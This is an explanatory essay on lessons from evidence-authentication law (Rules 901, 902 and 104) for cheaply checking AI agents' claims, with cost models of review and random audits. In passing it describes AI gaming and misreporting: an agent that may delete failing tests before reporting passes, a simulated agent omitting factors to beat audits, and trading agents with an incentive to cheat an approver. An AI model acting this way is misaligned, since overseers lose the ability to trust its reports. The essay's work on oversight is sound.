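# Making AI claims cheap to verify: lessons from the law of authenticating evidence

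## What authentication means in law and why it bears on AI claims

In the law of evidence, a party authenticates an item by showing that it is what the party says it is. For example, the party might show that a letter came from the person who seems to have signed it, or that a bag of powder is the bag the police seized. Authenticating the letter does not establish that its contents are true. In United States federal courts, the main provision is Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which Congress enacted in 1975. Judges cannot investigate every exhibit from scratch, and the rules do not require them to. Most items need only a modest showing, and the "self-authenticating" documents in Rule 902 need none, so close scrutiny is reserved for items that somebody disputes.

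People who supervise AI systems have a similar problem. A model produces claims quickly, and a person or another program must decide which to accept, usually with less time than the model and on some tasks less skill. Overseers get little use out of the system if they reject everything they haven't personally checked, but they can't accept everything without giving up oversight. They therefore have to sort claims by the support that comes with them, and scrutinize most closely those with weak support or high stakes.

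An invented example will make this concrete. A coding agent, meaning an AI system that edits and runs software on its own, has rewritten the part of a program that handles dates. It reports:

> All 412 tests pass. The library's manual says time zones default to UTC. The new routine is correct for every valid date. I found no other problems.

The four sentences sound equally confident but have quite different kinds of support. The test claim rests on a record, the output of the program that ran the tests. The manual claim rests on a quotation, which the overseer can look up. The correctness claim covers every date the routine might be given, so no single record or passage could establish it. For the claim that there are no other problems, the overseer has only the agent's judgement.

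### Where courts and overseers differ

When one side offers an exhibit at trial, the opposing party has good reason to look for faults in it. The rules of evidence rely on this. Under Rule 103, a party who wants to argue on appeal that the judge wrongly admitted an exhibit must normally have objected at the time and stated the ground. The judge can therefore check most exhibits only lightly, because silence from a motivated opponent is some sign that nothing is wrong. An overseer gets no such sign about the 412 tests unless someone has arranged for a second person or model to look for faults.

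Witnesses also testify under oath, and faking an exhibit is a crime. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the federal rules, discussed fabricated video at its May 2026 meeting, where one member stressed that the threat of prosecution still deters litigants from offering it. Although a model cannot go to prison, its developer can retrain or withdraw it. This may make false reports rarer, but it is far from clear that it deters a model the way a possible perjury charge deters a witness.

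A trial has a limited number of exhibits, while an agent may make thousands of claims in a working day. Courts also see few disputes over fabrication by AI. The same committee had the results of a survey by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, in which 15 of the 931 trial judges who answered had encountered a claim that an exhibit was a deepfake. The survey doesn't count fakes that went unchallenged, and there are presumably some. Even so, courts apply the low bar for authentication in a setting where most exhibits are genuine, and the committee has so far kept in reserve a draft Rule 901(c) that would raise the bar once an opponent produces real evidence of fabrication. An overseer can't assume that agents' reports are as dependable as most court exhibits, because their dependability varies with the model and the task and has to be measured.

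An overseer has some advantages over a court. A court cannot repeat the events in dispute, but an overseer can often rerun the tests, or start the same model afresh on the same task and compare the answers. The overseer may also have the trace, a sequential record of the agent's actions and what its tools returned, which is a fuller account of events than most litigants get.

For these reasons, the comparison between evidence law and AI oversight rests largely on reasoning about how each practice works, and it borrows no experimental results from one to the other. The two literatures seldom cite each other. Legal writing on AI mostly concerns AI output that a party wants to show a jury. *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (Grimm, Grossman and Cormack, 2021) is a guide for judges and lawyers who must decide whether such output should be admitted. *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and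 Unacknowledged AI-Generated Evidence* (Grossman and Grimm, 2025) distinguishes output that everyone agrees came from an AI system from items that one side calls authentic and the other calls fake. Both works bear on parts of the overseer's problem, but they are about courtrooms, where a judge and two sets of lawyers examine the output, and the overseer of a coding agent has no such help.

### A low bar, and who decides

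Rule 901(a), as printed in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), requires the proponent, the party offering an item, to back up its account of what the item is with evidence "sufficient to support a finding" in its favour. If the item is a letter, the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find it genuine. If so, the jury sees the letter. The opponent may still argue that it is forged, and the jury may agree.

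The drafters' notes to the rule, which appear in the United States Code's *Article IX. Authentication and Identification* (2011), repeat the complaint that the older common-law practice did little to stop forgeries, while litigants spent time and money proving the origin of genuine papers that showed their origin on their face. The drafters kept the requirement anyway. Pretrial procedures could settle many of these questions by agreement, but the drafters expected real controversies to keep arising, especially in criminal cases, where such procedures are harder to use.

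Rule 901(a) is one application of a wider division of labour in Rule 104. Rule 104 governs preliminary questions, which are the facts somebody must settle before a court can admit an item of evidence, and it has two standards for settling them.

Rule 104(a) covers questions such as whether a witness is qualified, whether a privilege applies and whether evidence is admissible. The Supreme Court held in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987) that the judge must be persuaded of the relevant facts by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that they are more likely true than not. The judge may consider inadmissible material, because the rules of evidence, except those on privilege, do not apply here.

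Rule 104(b) covers evidence that matters only if some further fact is true. Berman (2026), in *My Old Friend, “Conditional Relevance,” May Not Be Dead*, reproduces the drafters' example of a letter that seems to come from Y. The letter is worthless as an admission by Y unless Y wrote or authorised it. The proponent needs only enough evidence for a jury to find such a fact. The Supreme Court described the judge's task in *Huddleston v. United States* (1988), where the fact in question was whether some televisions were stolen. The judge looks at all the evidence in the case and asks whether a jury could reasonably conclude that theft was more likely than not, without weighing the witnesses' credibility or deciding whether the government has proved the theft.

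Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Y wrote the letter. If Rule 104(a) governed authorship, the judge would exclude the letter. Under Rule 104(b), the judge would admit it if a reasonable juror could look at the same evidence and put the chance at 51 percent. Authentication falls under Rule 104(b), the less demanding test, as the drafters expressly state in their notes.

The Judicial Conference of the United States' *Preliminary Draft of Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2026) gives a good short reason for letting a jury see a letter that the judge thinks is probably forged. According to its explanatory note, the jury is as well placed as the judge to find the fact on some questions, and is unlikely to be misled in the process. The note lists Rule 901 among the rules to which this reasoning applies. The low bar for authentication is therefore a sensible first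 stage, because a competent jury decides at the second stage whether the letter is genuine.

Overseers should be most careful about copying the courts here. A lenient program for screening an agent's reports does little harm if a skilled reviewer then studies whatever gets through. Many deployments have no such reviewer. Code that passes the screen goes straight into the product, so the overseer has in effect decided the case using the test for whether a jury may see a letter. When there is only one check, the stricter standard of Rule 104(a) is the better model, and even that may be too weak where mistakes would be serious.

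In August 2026, the Judicial Conference published a draft amendment to Rule 104 that would write the preponderance standard into Rule 104(a) and remove the idea of "conditional relevance" from Rule 104(b). The drafters argue that nearly every item of evidence depends on some further fact for its relevance, so the special category doesn't distinguish anything. Instead, the proponent would have to show that a jury could reasonably find the evidence relevant. According to the note, this is the same standard in new words, and Rule 901(a) keeps its own wording, so the standard for authentication would not change. The public can comment until 15 February 2027, and the change could take effect on 1 December 2028 at the earliest.

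### What the proponent claims

To authenticate an item under Rule 901(a), a party must offer evidence that it is "what the proponent claims it is". Lawyers seldom ask what that phrase requires. Johnson (2025) argues in *What Authentication Requires* that the phrase has two readings and that courts switch between them without noticing.

The central case is *People v. Walker*, a California murder prosecution. The victim had died of gunshot wounds, and the police had found nine-millimetre casings at the scene but no gun. On the defendant's phone they found photographs of handguns, one of which showed him holding what looked like a nine-millimetre pistol. The defence objected that nobody had shown that the guns were real or that one of them was the murder weapon. The appeal court rejected the objection because the pictures were what the prosecution had said they were, photos of guns from the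 defendant's phone.

Johnson calls this the descriptive reading. The proponent has to support only what the proponent claims about the item. The rival, prescriptive reading requires support for every fact on which the item's relevance depends. Applied strictly in *Walker*, it would have kept the photographs out, because the prosecution had no evidence that one of the guns in them was the gun that killed the victim. Most courts seem to follow the prescriptive reading, at least in name. Johnson defends the descriptive one as closer to the rule's text.

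Whichever reading is right for courts, the distinction is useful to an overseer. The agent in the example might attach a file and claim only that it is the output of the test program, which is quick to confirm. If it instead claims that the program in its present state passes its full set of tests, the overseer also needs to know that the run came after the last edit and that the agent had not deleted the tests that used to fail. A proponent can always make authentication easier by claiming less. This does limited damage in court, because the opponent will point out how little the modest claim proves. An overseer skimming a report has nobody to do that, and may well confirm the modest claim and then act as if the ambitious one had been confirmed.

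### The ordinary routes

Rule 901(b) gives ten examples of evidence that is good enough. They are illustrations, and a proponent may use some other method.

- A witness who knows the item can say what it is, as when someone who watched a contract being signed identifies it, or an officer accounts for seized drugs up to the day of trial.
- Someone who already knew a person's handwriting, and did not study it for the lawsuit, can give an opinion that a specimen is genuine.
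- An expert or the jury can compare the item with another specimen whose origin the proponent has already shown.
- The item's own contents and style may point to its source, for instance when a letter mentions facts that only its supposed author knew.
- A person who has heard a voice, at any time, can identify it on a recording or a telephone line.
- For an outgoing telephone call, the proponent can show that the caller dialled the right number and that the circumstances, which may include the answerer giving a name, fit the person or business in question.
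- A public record counts as authentic on evidence that it came from the office that keeps such records.
- An old document or data file qualifies if it is at least 20 years old, looks unsuspicious and turned up where a genuine one would probably be.
- A description of a process or system, with evidence that it gives accurate results, can authenticate what the process produced; the drafters had X-rays and early computers in mind.
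- Any method that a federal statute or a Supreme Court rule allows will also do.

Most of these ways of authenticating an item depend on people or places: somebody saw the item, recognizes the handwriting, or found it where it would be expected. Several of them are weaker when the item is an AI agent's report. Often nobody watched the agent work, and its style is poor evidence of its identity because a model can write in almost any style. Private facts in a letter help identify its author because few people knew them, but an agent with access to a company's files can produce private facts about any employee, so those facts don't point to a particular author. Evidence of custody (where the record came from) and process (what kind of system made it) holds up better.

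### Four questions about one text message

Authentication is one of several tests that an exhibit has to pass, and newcomers tend to confuse them. In another invented case, Lee sues Dana over a loan and offers a screenshot of a text message that reads, "I'll pay back the $5,000 on Friday."

Dana may deny having sent the message, which raises the question of whether it is genuine. According to Johnson, courts generally want some evidence of who wrote a message, even when the witness claims only to have copied it from a screen. In *State v. Eleck*, a Connecticut case, the witness claimed only that he had printed a Facebook exchange from his own computer. The court still required evidence that the woman who owned the other account had sent the messages herself, since somebody else could have been using it.

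Reliability here means how often the process that recorded the evidence gives correct results. Dana may have sent a message, but the phone may have stamped it with the wrong date, or the export software may have dropped half the conversation. For AI systems, Grimm and colleagues split reliability into "validity", which is accuracy at the intended task, and "reliability", which is consistency across similar circumstances. Rule 901(b)(9), the rule's example about processes, blurs the distinction between authenticity and reliability because it makes accuracy a way of proving authenticity. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses Professor Imwinkelried's proposal to repeal it on roughly that ground, and a draft Rule 707 would have judges test the reliability of some AI output separately.

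The drafters' notes to Rule 901 warn that an authentic item may still be inadmissible for other reasons, such as hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside the trial that a party offers to prove that what it asserts is true. The objection to it is that the other side cannot question the person who made the statement. Dana's own words are usually admissible against Dana, but a text from Dana's brother saying "Dana owes Lee $5,000" would face a hearsay objection even if nobody doubted that he wrote it. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks the hearsay rule probably does not apply to output from an AI system, because the rule's remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a machine process.

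Evidence is relevant under Rule 401 if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters more or less probable. The message easily meets that test, but it may not show that Dana owes the money today, because Dana may have paid on the Friday or the message may concern a different debt. The jury decides whether the message proves the debt.

An overseer can ask the same questions about the agent's report. The test claim is genuine if the output really came from the test program, running on the current code. Its reliability depends on whether that program counts correctly, for example by not reporting skipped tests as passes. The agent's sentence is also a second-hand account of a log, which is the closest parallel here to hearsay, so the overseer would do better to read the log itself. And 412 passes are weak evidence that the code handles dates correctly if none of the tests includes 29 February.

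For the manual claim, the overseer can confirm that the passage exists in the right edition and still find that it doesn't support what the agent said. For example, the default might apply only on servers. Manuals are also sometimes wrong about the software. The correctness claim leaves almost nothing to authenticate, because everyone agrees that the agent made it. Whether to accept it depends on the argument for it, which the agent has not supplied.

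The agent's claim that it found no other problems is even harder to check. The claim is indisputably authentic, but that helps little, and there is no log or passage to compare it with. It would be literally true even if the agent had never looked. The overseer needs to know how often this agent finds a further fault when a program like this one contains one.

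## What a check costs and when it can be skipped

An overseer could check the coding agent's four sentences in an afternoon. If the agent makes four thousand claims a day, the overseer needs a rule for deciding which ones to leave alone. A simple formula sets out the costs that the rule has to balance. For one claim:

> expected cost = a + q·r + (1 − q)·e·L

Here *a* is the cost of an automatic check, such as a program that reruns the tests. A person reviews a share *q* of the claims, at a cost of *r* each. A fraction *e* of the unreviewed claims are wrong, and each wrong claim causes a loss *L*. We generously assume that reviewers catch every error in the claims they review.

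Suppose the automatic check takes 0.1 minutes, a review takes two minutes, 5 percent of all claims are wrong and an uncaught error takes an hour to repair. Including repairs, reviewing everything takes an average of 2.1 minutes per claim, and reviewing nothing takes 3.1. Reviewing a random half takes 2.6, midway between the two, because the unreviewed half still has a 5 percent error rate. But if the overseer can use some signal to put 80 percent of the errors in the reviewed half, the error rate in the unreviewed half, *e*, drops to 2 percent and the average time to 1.7 minutes. Partial review therefore takes less time than full review only if the overseer can tell which claims are more likely to be wrong.

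*Auditing the Judge* (Gulati and Wunder, 2026) gives the exact relation behind that calculation. The error rate among unreviewed claims equals the overall error rate times the share of errors that review misses, divided by the share of claims left unreviewed. Here that is 0.05 × 0.2 / 0.5, or 2 percent. Reviewing a claim is worthwhile when its chance of error times *L* exceeds *r*, so in the example the overseer should skip claims with less than a 3.3 percent chance of being wrong.

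Both *r* and *L* vary from claim to claim, so the most suspicious claim isn't always the best one to review. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Risk Is Not Review Value* on 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, with time to review one in five. Ranking by suspicion alone caught almost as many wrong answers as a ranking that also weighed how fixable and how serious each error was. But only about 43 of the errors it caught could be corrected from the available evidence, compared with about 102 for the second ranking. The second ranking did leave more of the severe errors unreviewed. Its advantage also matters less to an overseer who can simply reject a wrong claim, because the study gave credit only for repairs.

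Automatic checks also add cost. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) measured checks in which further model calls criticise, vote on or judge an output. A single check could multiply the cost of a task by up to 53.2, and some checks made accuracy worse. The team then planted faults at each step of multi-step workflows to see which spoiled the final answer. Faults in the last step did the most damage, followed by faults in the first, while later steps often repaired mistakes in the middle. If the budget covers only a few checks, they should go on the first and last steps.

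The methods that courts and overseers use to make checking easier affect different terms of the formula. The pairing of methods with terms below is based on analysis rather than measurement.

| Device | Term it mainly lowers | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Certification by a qualified person | *q*, since nobody inspects the item unless someone objects | The signer's time |
| Custody record or tamper-evident log | *r*, since the reviewer need not reconstruct the item's history | Logging and storage |
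| Comparison of a report with the trace | *e*, by catching false reports automatically | A higher *a* |
| Checkable quotation | *r*, since the reviewer knows where to look | Effort by whoever makes the claim |
| Proof or checkable certificate | *q* and *e*, for the exact property proved | Effort to produce the proof, plus a small *a* |
| Reliability test | *q*, by showing which kinds of claim are safe to skip | A set of cases with known answers |
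| Rule on who must prove what | *r*, by moving work to the party making the claim | True claims lost for want of support |

### How much review is left

The review burden is the share of output that a person must still inspect to keep errors below a set limit. Ahuja (2026) measured it in *The Checking Problem* for six kinds of document work in financial services, including extracting terms from fund documents, reconciling balances and classifying clients. Four models did each task three times in each of three versions, producing 5,093 scored elements. In the plain version, the model only did the task. In the governed version, it also had to cite a source passage and state its confidence for each element, and decline to answer where the document gave no answer. The verified version added a second pass in which the model checked its own output.

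Ahuja set a limit of 1 percent on remaining errors. The minutes in the table assume 1,000 elements and two minutes per review.

| | Plain | Citations and confidence | With added self-check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 96.2% | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Review burden | 100% | 48.8% | 43.5% |
| Review time | 2,000 min | 976 min | 870 min |
| Error limit held | 20 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Average running time | 9.7 s | 11.9 s | 22.1 s |

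Citations and stated confidence save about 17 hours of review per 1,000 elements but don't make the output more accurate. The self-check saves another 106 minutes but nearly doubles the running time. Repairing two additional errors, at an hour each, would take more than the 106 minutes saved.

The version with citations and confidence broke the error limit in 3 of 20 combinations of model and task, although Ahuja's abstract describes the self-check version as the only one that broke it. The version with citations and confidence kept to the limit in 17 combinations and the self-check version in 16, a difference too small to mean much. The plain version kept to the limit only because a person reviewed everything.

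To get the burden figures, Ahuja chose a confidence threshold on half the cases, applied it to the other half, and measured the share that fell below it. Choosing the threshold after seeing which answers were wrong would have given burdens of 37.5, 40.0 and 47.0 percent. Nobody can do this in practice, so a vendor who quotes these hindsight figures understates the work, by a factor of 2.7 for plain output.

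The self-check's realistic burden of 43.5 percent is lower than the hindsight figure, which is supposed to be a lower bound. The most likely explanation is that the thresholds were too lenient on new cases. They let through too many errors in 4 of the 20 combinations, where meeting the target would have required more review.

There is also reason to doubt that stated confidence accounted for most of the drop in errors. Ahuja measured the signal by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct element has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing would score 0.5. The averages were 0.63 with citations and confidence and 0.65 with the self-check, but only 0.52 on summaries of real filings. Cutting errors from 5.2 percent to 1 percent means catching about four in five of them, which would be hard to do with so weak a signal when a person reviews only half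 the output.

The tasks behind the average probably differ a lot, so an overseer shouldn't expect to skip half the checking on every job. The models extracted fixed fields without error, so almost any threshold would have been safe there, but they got about a fifth of the reconciliation elements wrong. Someone who knew the models' record on field extraction could skip most of the checking on that task even without stated confidence, contrary to Ahuja's claim that such output always needs full review.

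The citations did not affect the calculated burden because the simulated reviewer sorted by confidence alone. They probably shorten each review, but Ahuja did not time the reviews. If citations cut a review from two minutes to one, the total would fall from 976 minutes to 488.

The percentages are best read as a first estimate, because they come from a small study by one independent researcher, who chose the tasks and the pass marks. Four of the six tasks used synthetic documents, which are tidier than real ones, so the burden of checking real ones is probably higher. One answer key was also wrong, and two models lost marks for correct answers until Ahuja noticed an implausible result.

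### Better ways to choose what to skip

A medical study supports the general pattern and suggests a better signal than stated confidence. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication* (Oni, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026), a model decided when cancer patients had moved from one course of treatment to the next. Clinicians had already judged all 136 cases, so the team could simulate different orders of review. Reducing the share of patients with an uncaught mistake to 5 percent required reviewing 81.9 percent of patients in random order, but only 62.2 percent when review started with the model's least confident cases. The model had rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 for 96 percent of its decisions, so the ratings did little to distinguish them.

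The team's own method needed 44.6 percent. It groups similar decisions, counts how often clinicians have overturned the model on each kind, and combines that count with a starting estimate, which has a fixed weight of 4. If the starting estimate was 20 percent and clinicians have overturned 3 of 10 decisions of one kind, the new estimate is (3 + 4 × 0.2) / (10 + 4), or 27 percent. This works because the errors clustered. Decisions involving stem-cell transplants were 9 percent of the total but 34 percent of the errors.

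These figures also involve some hindsight, since they count review only until the error rate actually reached 5 percent, and a hospital would not know when that happened. If it relied on the method's own running estimate, it would typically have stopped after reviewing 56 percent of cases, or 84 percent using the model's stated confidence. Even a perfect sorter, which sent clinicians only the wrong cases, would have needed them to review 29.8 percent, because the model made mistakes on so many patients. Only a more accurate model could reduce review below that level.

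Another option is to train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal activity. Gulati and Wunder found that with 5 percent of answers under review, a probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the model's own verdict did, across six combinations of model and mathematics test. In one combination, the probe caught 9.3 points more even though the two signals had no clear difference in AUC. AUC averages over every possible amount of review, including amounts that nobody would pay for, so overseers should compare signals at the budget they have. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that probes beat signals from the output on financial questions for two of three models. Gulati and Wunder's probes got worse when moved to a different test, so a probe needs fresh validation for each job.

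### Why some checks should be random

An overseer who reviews only doubtful-looking claims never learns how often the confident ones are wrong. That error rate is *e* in the formula, and the overseer can estimate it by checking a random sample of the skipped claims. The sample has to be fairly large, because it takes 300 checks without an error to be about 95 percent sure that the rate is below 1 percent. At two minutes each, those checks take ten hours, so they make sense only when the result will apply to many later batches.

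Random audits may also discourage unsupported claims. Let *g* be what an agent gains when such a claim passes, *F* the penalty when an audit exposes it, and *p* the chance of an audit. With perfect detection, the expected payoff is (1 − p)·g − p·F. The claim does not pay if

> p ≥ g / (g + F)

*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) derives a version that also includes the cost of writing each kind of report, and it reduces to this one when those costs are equal. If the gain is 1 and the penalty 4, auditing one claim in five is enough. For 1,000 claims, that means 200 audits, which take 400 minutes at two minutes each.

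Real audits miss some unsupported claims. If an audit exposes an unsupported claim only with probability *d*, the required audit rate rises to g / (d·(g + F)). In the example, the overseer must audit 40 percent of claims if audits catch half of the unsupported ones they examine, and every claim if they catch a fifth. If they catch less than a fifth, even auditing every claim is not enough, and the overseer needs better audits or a larger penalty.

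The overseer can also audit less often if it rewards the agent for admitting that it could not confirm something. If the reward is *h*, the threshold with perfect detection falls to (g − h) / (g + F). In the example, a reward of 0.5 halves the audit rate to 10 percent. The overseer must still make sure that the agent doesn't collect this reward by giving up on easy work.

There is little evidence so far that today's models respond to audits in this way. Bańka and Chudziak had one AI agent propose trades and another approve them, with 30 percent of proposals audited. With a gain of 2 and a penalty of 1, the formula puts the audit rate needed to deter cheating at two-thirds or more, so the agents should have had an incentive to cheat. Yet only 0.4 percent of approved trades broke the rules. Bańka and Chudziak credit deterrence, but something else probably kept the figure low, perhaps the approval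 rules or the model's ordinary tendency to report accurately. Their audits could also use the true answer, which few overseers have.

How an overseer chooses what to audit affects whether an agent reports truthfully. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that report which parts of a question influenced their answers. When auditors check the factors that a model calls important, the model can avoid losing points by leaving a factor out, because audits are noisy and even a truthful report loses a few points when tested. A simulated agent that maximised its score left out 36.9 percent of factors. When the auditors set aside a tenth of their budget for checks chosen without regard to the report, about 98 percent of the agent's reports were truthful. Real models followed the same incentives closely when they saw a table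 of payoffs, and much less when they had only a description of the rule. The lesson for an overseer is to use some of the audit budget on claims that the agent has given no reason to doubt.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) draws on the economist Gary Becker's account of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain against the chance and severity of punishment. For a model in training, a penalty is a low score that changes its internal weights so that similar behaviour becomes less likely. The model need not know about the penalty or fear it. After training, a failed audit changes nothing in the model unless the developer uses the result in later training. Penalties may also teach a model to avoid only the kinds of unsupported claim that audits can detect.

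Larger penalties may not help if the auditor is also a model in training. Agarwal and colleagues reward their auditor for catching errors and penalize it for each audit. As the other model improves, audits catch fewer errors and the auditor learns to audit less, until bad answers become rewarding again. At equilibrium in their equations, a harsher penalty reduces auditing and leaves the share of good answers unchanged. They address this by adjusting the rewards throughout training, which cut false output on programming problems by up to 52 percent in a small model. An overseer who fixes the audit rate in advance avoids this problem.

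### Will checking become the bottleneck?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. In their model, automating a task costs less as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result depends on an expert's wage and experience, and on how long it takes to learn whether the work was right. That may be milliseconds for a programming error or years for an investment, and more computing power does not shorten the wait. Automation also removes the junior work through which people become experts, so competent checkers may become scarcer. Firms will then be tempted to deploy unverified work, because others bear part of the harm.

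Part of this conclusion follows from how Catalini and colleagues define verification. They count a check as human verification only while nobody has reduced it to a measurement. Once a program can do the check, for example by running tests on software, they reclassify it as automated work. Automation therefore can't make verification in their sense cheap, although it still gives an overseer a much cheaper check.

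Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a similar result by assuming that people must inspect a fixed fraction of whatever an AI system produces. Human effort then grows in proportion to output, and better models reduce the effort per task without changing that pattern. Liang acknowledges that the assumption fails where machines can check correctness, as with proofs or well-tested code. His simulations use the same assumptions, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

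Ahuja's figures allow a rough test. At a review burden of 48.8 percent, checking ten times the output, or 10,000 elements, would take ten times as long, or 163 hours. To stay within the original 16 hours, reviewers could check only 4.9 percent of the elements. But the models got 5.2 percent wrong, so reviewers would have to find errors equal to 4.2 percent of the total to reach the 1 percent limit. About 86 percent of the elements they checked would have to be errors, and no signal in these studies picks out errors nearly that precisely. For this kind of work, with these models, review is therefore a real bottleneck.

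The overseer would have less to check if the models made fewer mistakes. At an error rate below 1 percent, the overseer could meet the limit without routine review, sampling only enough work to confirm the rate. Catalini and colleagues leave this out because they treat unverified work as contributing nothing, however accurate it is. But people also give better models bigger jobs, so *L* may rise as fast as *e* falls.

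An automatic check may take little effort to run, but the results it accepts can become less reliable as new discoveries get harder to find. In *NOVA*, Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026) analyse systems that generate candidate discoveries and keep those that pass a check. For example, a check might accept every valid result and 1 percent of invalid ones. If 200 of 1,000 candidates are new and valid, it accepts those 200 and about 8 invalid ones. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 5 in 1,000 are new and valid, the same check accepts those 5 and about 10 invalid ones.

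### Who should do the work of making claims checkable?

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, argues that authors should do more to make their claims easy to check. A scientist knows which evidence supports which claim, but the paper leaves much of this implicit, so every reviewer has to reconstruct it. Ma proposes that authors also publish a "blueprint", a diagram that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. A reviewer could then examine one link without reading the whole paper, and software could flag claims with nothing supporting them.

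If the blueprint takes the author two hours and saves each reader 15 minutes, it breaks even at eight readers. A widely read paper easily exceeds that number, but an agent's report may have only one reader. The extra work can still be worthwhile there because a model does it quickly. In Ahuja's study, citations and stated confidence added about two seconds to the average running time and roughly halved review time, so they saved time overall even with a single overseer.

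Ma acknowledges that nobody has shown that blueprints save reviewers time. Journals could require them from authors without reducing reviewers' work, and a dishonest author could produce a convincing blueprint as easily as a convincing paper. Similarly, a model can attach a citation to a false claim in the same two seconds it needs for a true one. The overseer saves time only if checking the link between claim and evidence is quicker than investigating the claim from scratch.

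## Self-authenticating documents and why courts accept them

A litigant who offers a certified copy of a land deed does not have to bring the county recorder to court to say where it came from. Under Rule 902 the copy is self-authenticating, so the judge can accept it as genuine based on its form and the attached certificate. According to the notes to the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 902. Evidence That Is Self-Authenticating* (2014), courts and legislatures had built up a long list of such items, sometimes for reasons of policy but more often because a fake was very unlikely. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Minnesota Court Rules* includes a further reason from the committee behind the state's version of the rule, which is that formal proof would be difficult and inconvenient. In the cost formula, these items have a low *e* and a high *r*.

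Self-authentication satisfies only the authentication requirement. The opponent can still argue to the jury that a self-authenticated deed is a forgery, and can object to it on other grounds such as hearsay.

### The fourteen categories

| Category in Rule 902 | Example | Why courts accept it |
|---|---|---|
| (1) Sealed and signed public documents | A court order under seal | Forging a seal is a crime and fairly easy to detect |
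| (2) Signed public documents with no seal | A county surveyor's report | A second officer, who has a seal, vouches for the signature |
| (3) Foreign public documents | A French birth certificate | A diplomat or consul vouches for the official who signed |
| (4) Certified copies of public records | A copy of a recorded deed | The custodian certifies the copy, and the original stays on file |
| (5) Official publications | A printed volume of statutes | Anyone can compare it with other copies |
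| (6) Newspapers and periodicals | A page of a daily paper | People rarely forge them |
| (7) Trade labels | The brand name on a can | Trademark law punishes imitators |
| (8) Notarized documents | A signed and notarized contract | An officer certifies that the signer acknowledged it |
| (9) Commercial paper | A cheque | Commercial law already has rules on when to presume a signature genuine |
| (10) Items covered by a federal statute | The signature on a tax return | Congress has told courts to presume it genuine |
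| (11) Certified business records | A bank's account records | The business relies on them, and the certifier risks a penalty |
| (12) Certified foreign business records, in civil cases | A Swiss bank's records | The same, with the penalty under foreign law |
| (13) Certified machine records | A log of devices connected to a computer | A qualified person certifies that the process is accurate |
| (14) Certified copies of data | A copy of a phone's memory | A qualified person certifies that the copy matches |

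Most of these reasons come from the drafters' notes. For official publications, the drafters mention only that many statutes and decisions already accepted them, so the table's reason for that category is an inference.

Several of the older categories depend on appearance. A document qualifies under category 1 if it bears a seal "purporting to be" that of a listed government, and printed matter qualifies under category 6 if it purports to be a newspaper. The judge doesn't investigate whether the seal is real. This sensibly saved time when a good imitation took skill and equipment, and the drafters set stricter requirements where forgery was easier. For example, they thought a bare signature was easier to fake than a seal, so category 2 requires a certificate from a second officer.

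Foreign documents need a longer chain of certificates. A judge in Ohio can tell little from a French registrar's signature, so one official certifies the registrar's signature and position, another may certify that official's, and a diplomat or consul provides the final certificate. For good cause, the judge may accept a reasonable chance for all parties to investigate the document in place of that final certificate.

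Trade labels are self-authenticating partly for reasons of fairness. Earlier courts had disagreed about whether a brand name on a product was evidence of who made it. Some accepted the label on a Baby Ruth candy bar or a loaf of bread, while others rejected labels in cases against Green Giant and Campbell Soup. The drafters sided with the courts that accepted them. They thought the risk of forgery was minimal, and they pointed out that companies work hard to make the public rely on brand names. It is fair to ask a company that benefits from this reliance for evidence if it denies making a product that carries its label.

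Courts have reason to trust the contents of business records as well as their origin, unlike those of other self-authenticating documents. Staff make the records regularly enough to form careful habits, check them, and act on them afterwards. A bank also has little reason to slant its account records towards either side of a later lawsuit between two customers, although it may have more reason when the bank itself is being sued. The custodian usually certifies the records under penalty of perjury. Anyone certifying a foreign record must sign in a way that would subject them to criminal punishment in the country of signing if the certification were false.

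### Certifying a machine's records

Categories 13 and 14 took effect on 1 December 2017. *How Two New Rules for Self Authentication Will Save You Time* (2016) illustrates the need for them with the 2013 court-martial of Chelsea Manning, whom the army charged with leaking classified information. The prosecution offered an image of a WikiLeaks page listing its "most wanted" leaks, taken from the Wayback Machine, a web archive based in San Francisco. The judge decided that the image was not a business record, so a custodian's certificate was not enough to authenticate it. The judge agreed to admit it if the custodian travelled to Maryland to testify.

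The federal rules committee thought that journeys like this were often pointless. In the U.S. Courts' *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence*, it explains that a party would often pay to bring in a witness, only for the other side to concede authenticity beforehand or leave the testimony unchallenged. The committee gives no figures for how often this happened. Its remedy was to make the parties find out before trial whether they had a real dispute, using a procedure that already existed for business records:

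1. A qualified person signs a certification. Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, advises that it should set out the signer's qualifications, the steps that produced the exhibit, and the substance of what the signer would say in court. A bare assertion that the exhibit is authentic is not enough, because it would not be enough from a live witness.
2. Before the trial or hearing, the proponent gives the opponent reasonable written notice that it intends to use the exhibit.
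3. The proponent lets the opponent inspect both the exhibit and the certification.
4. The opponent decides whether to challenge them. This may require technical information or an expert, so a notice period that is fair for a simple printout may be too short for an unfamiliar system.
5. If nobody raises a timely challenge, the judge can find the exhibit authentic without a witness. If there is a real dispute, the proponent may have to call one.

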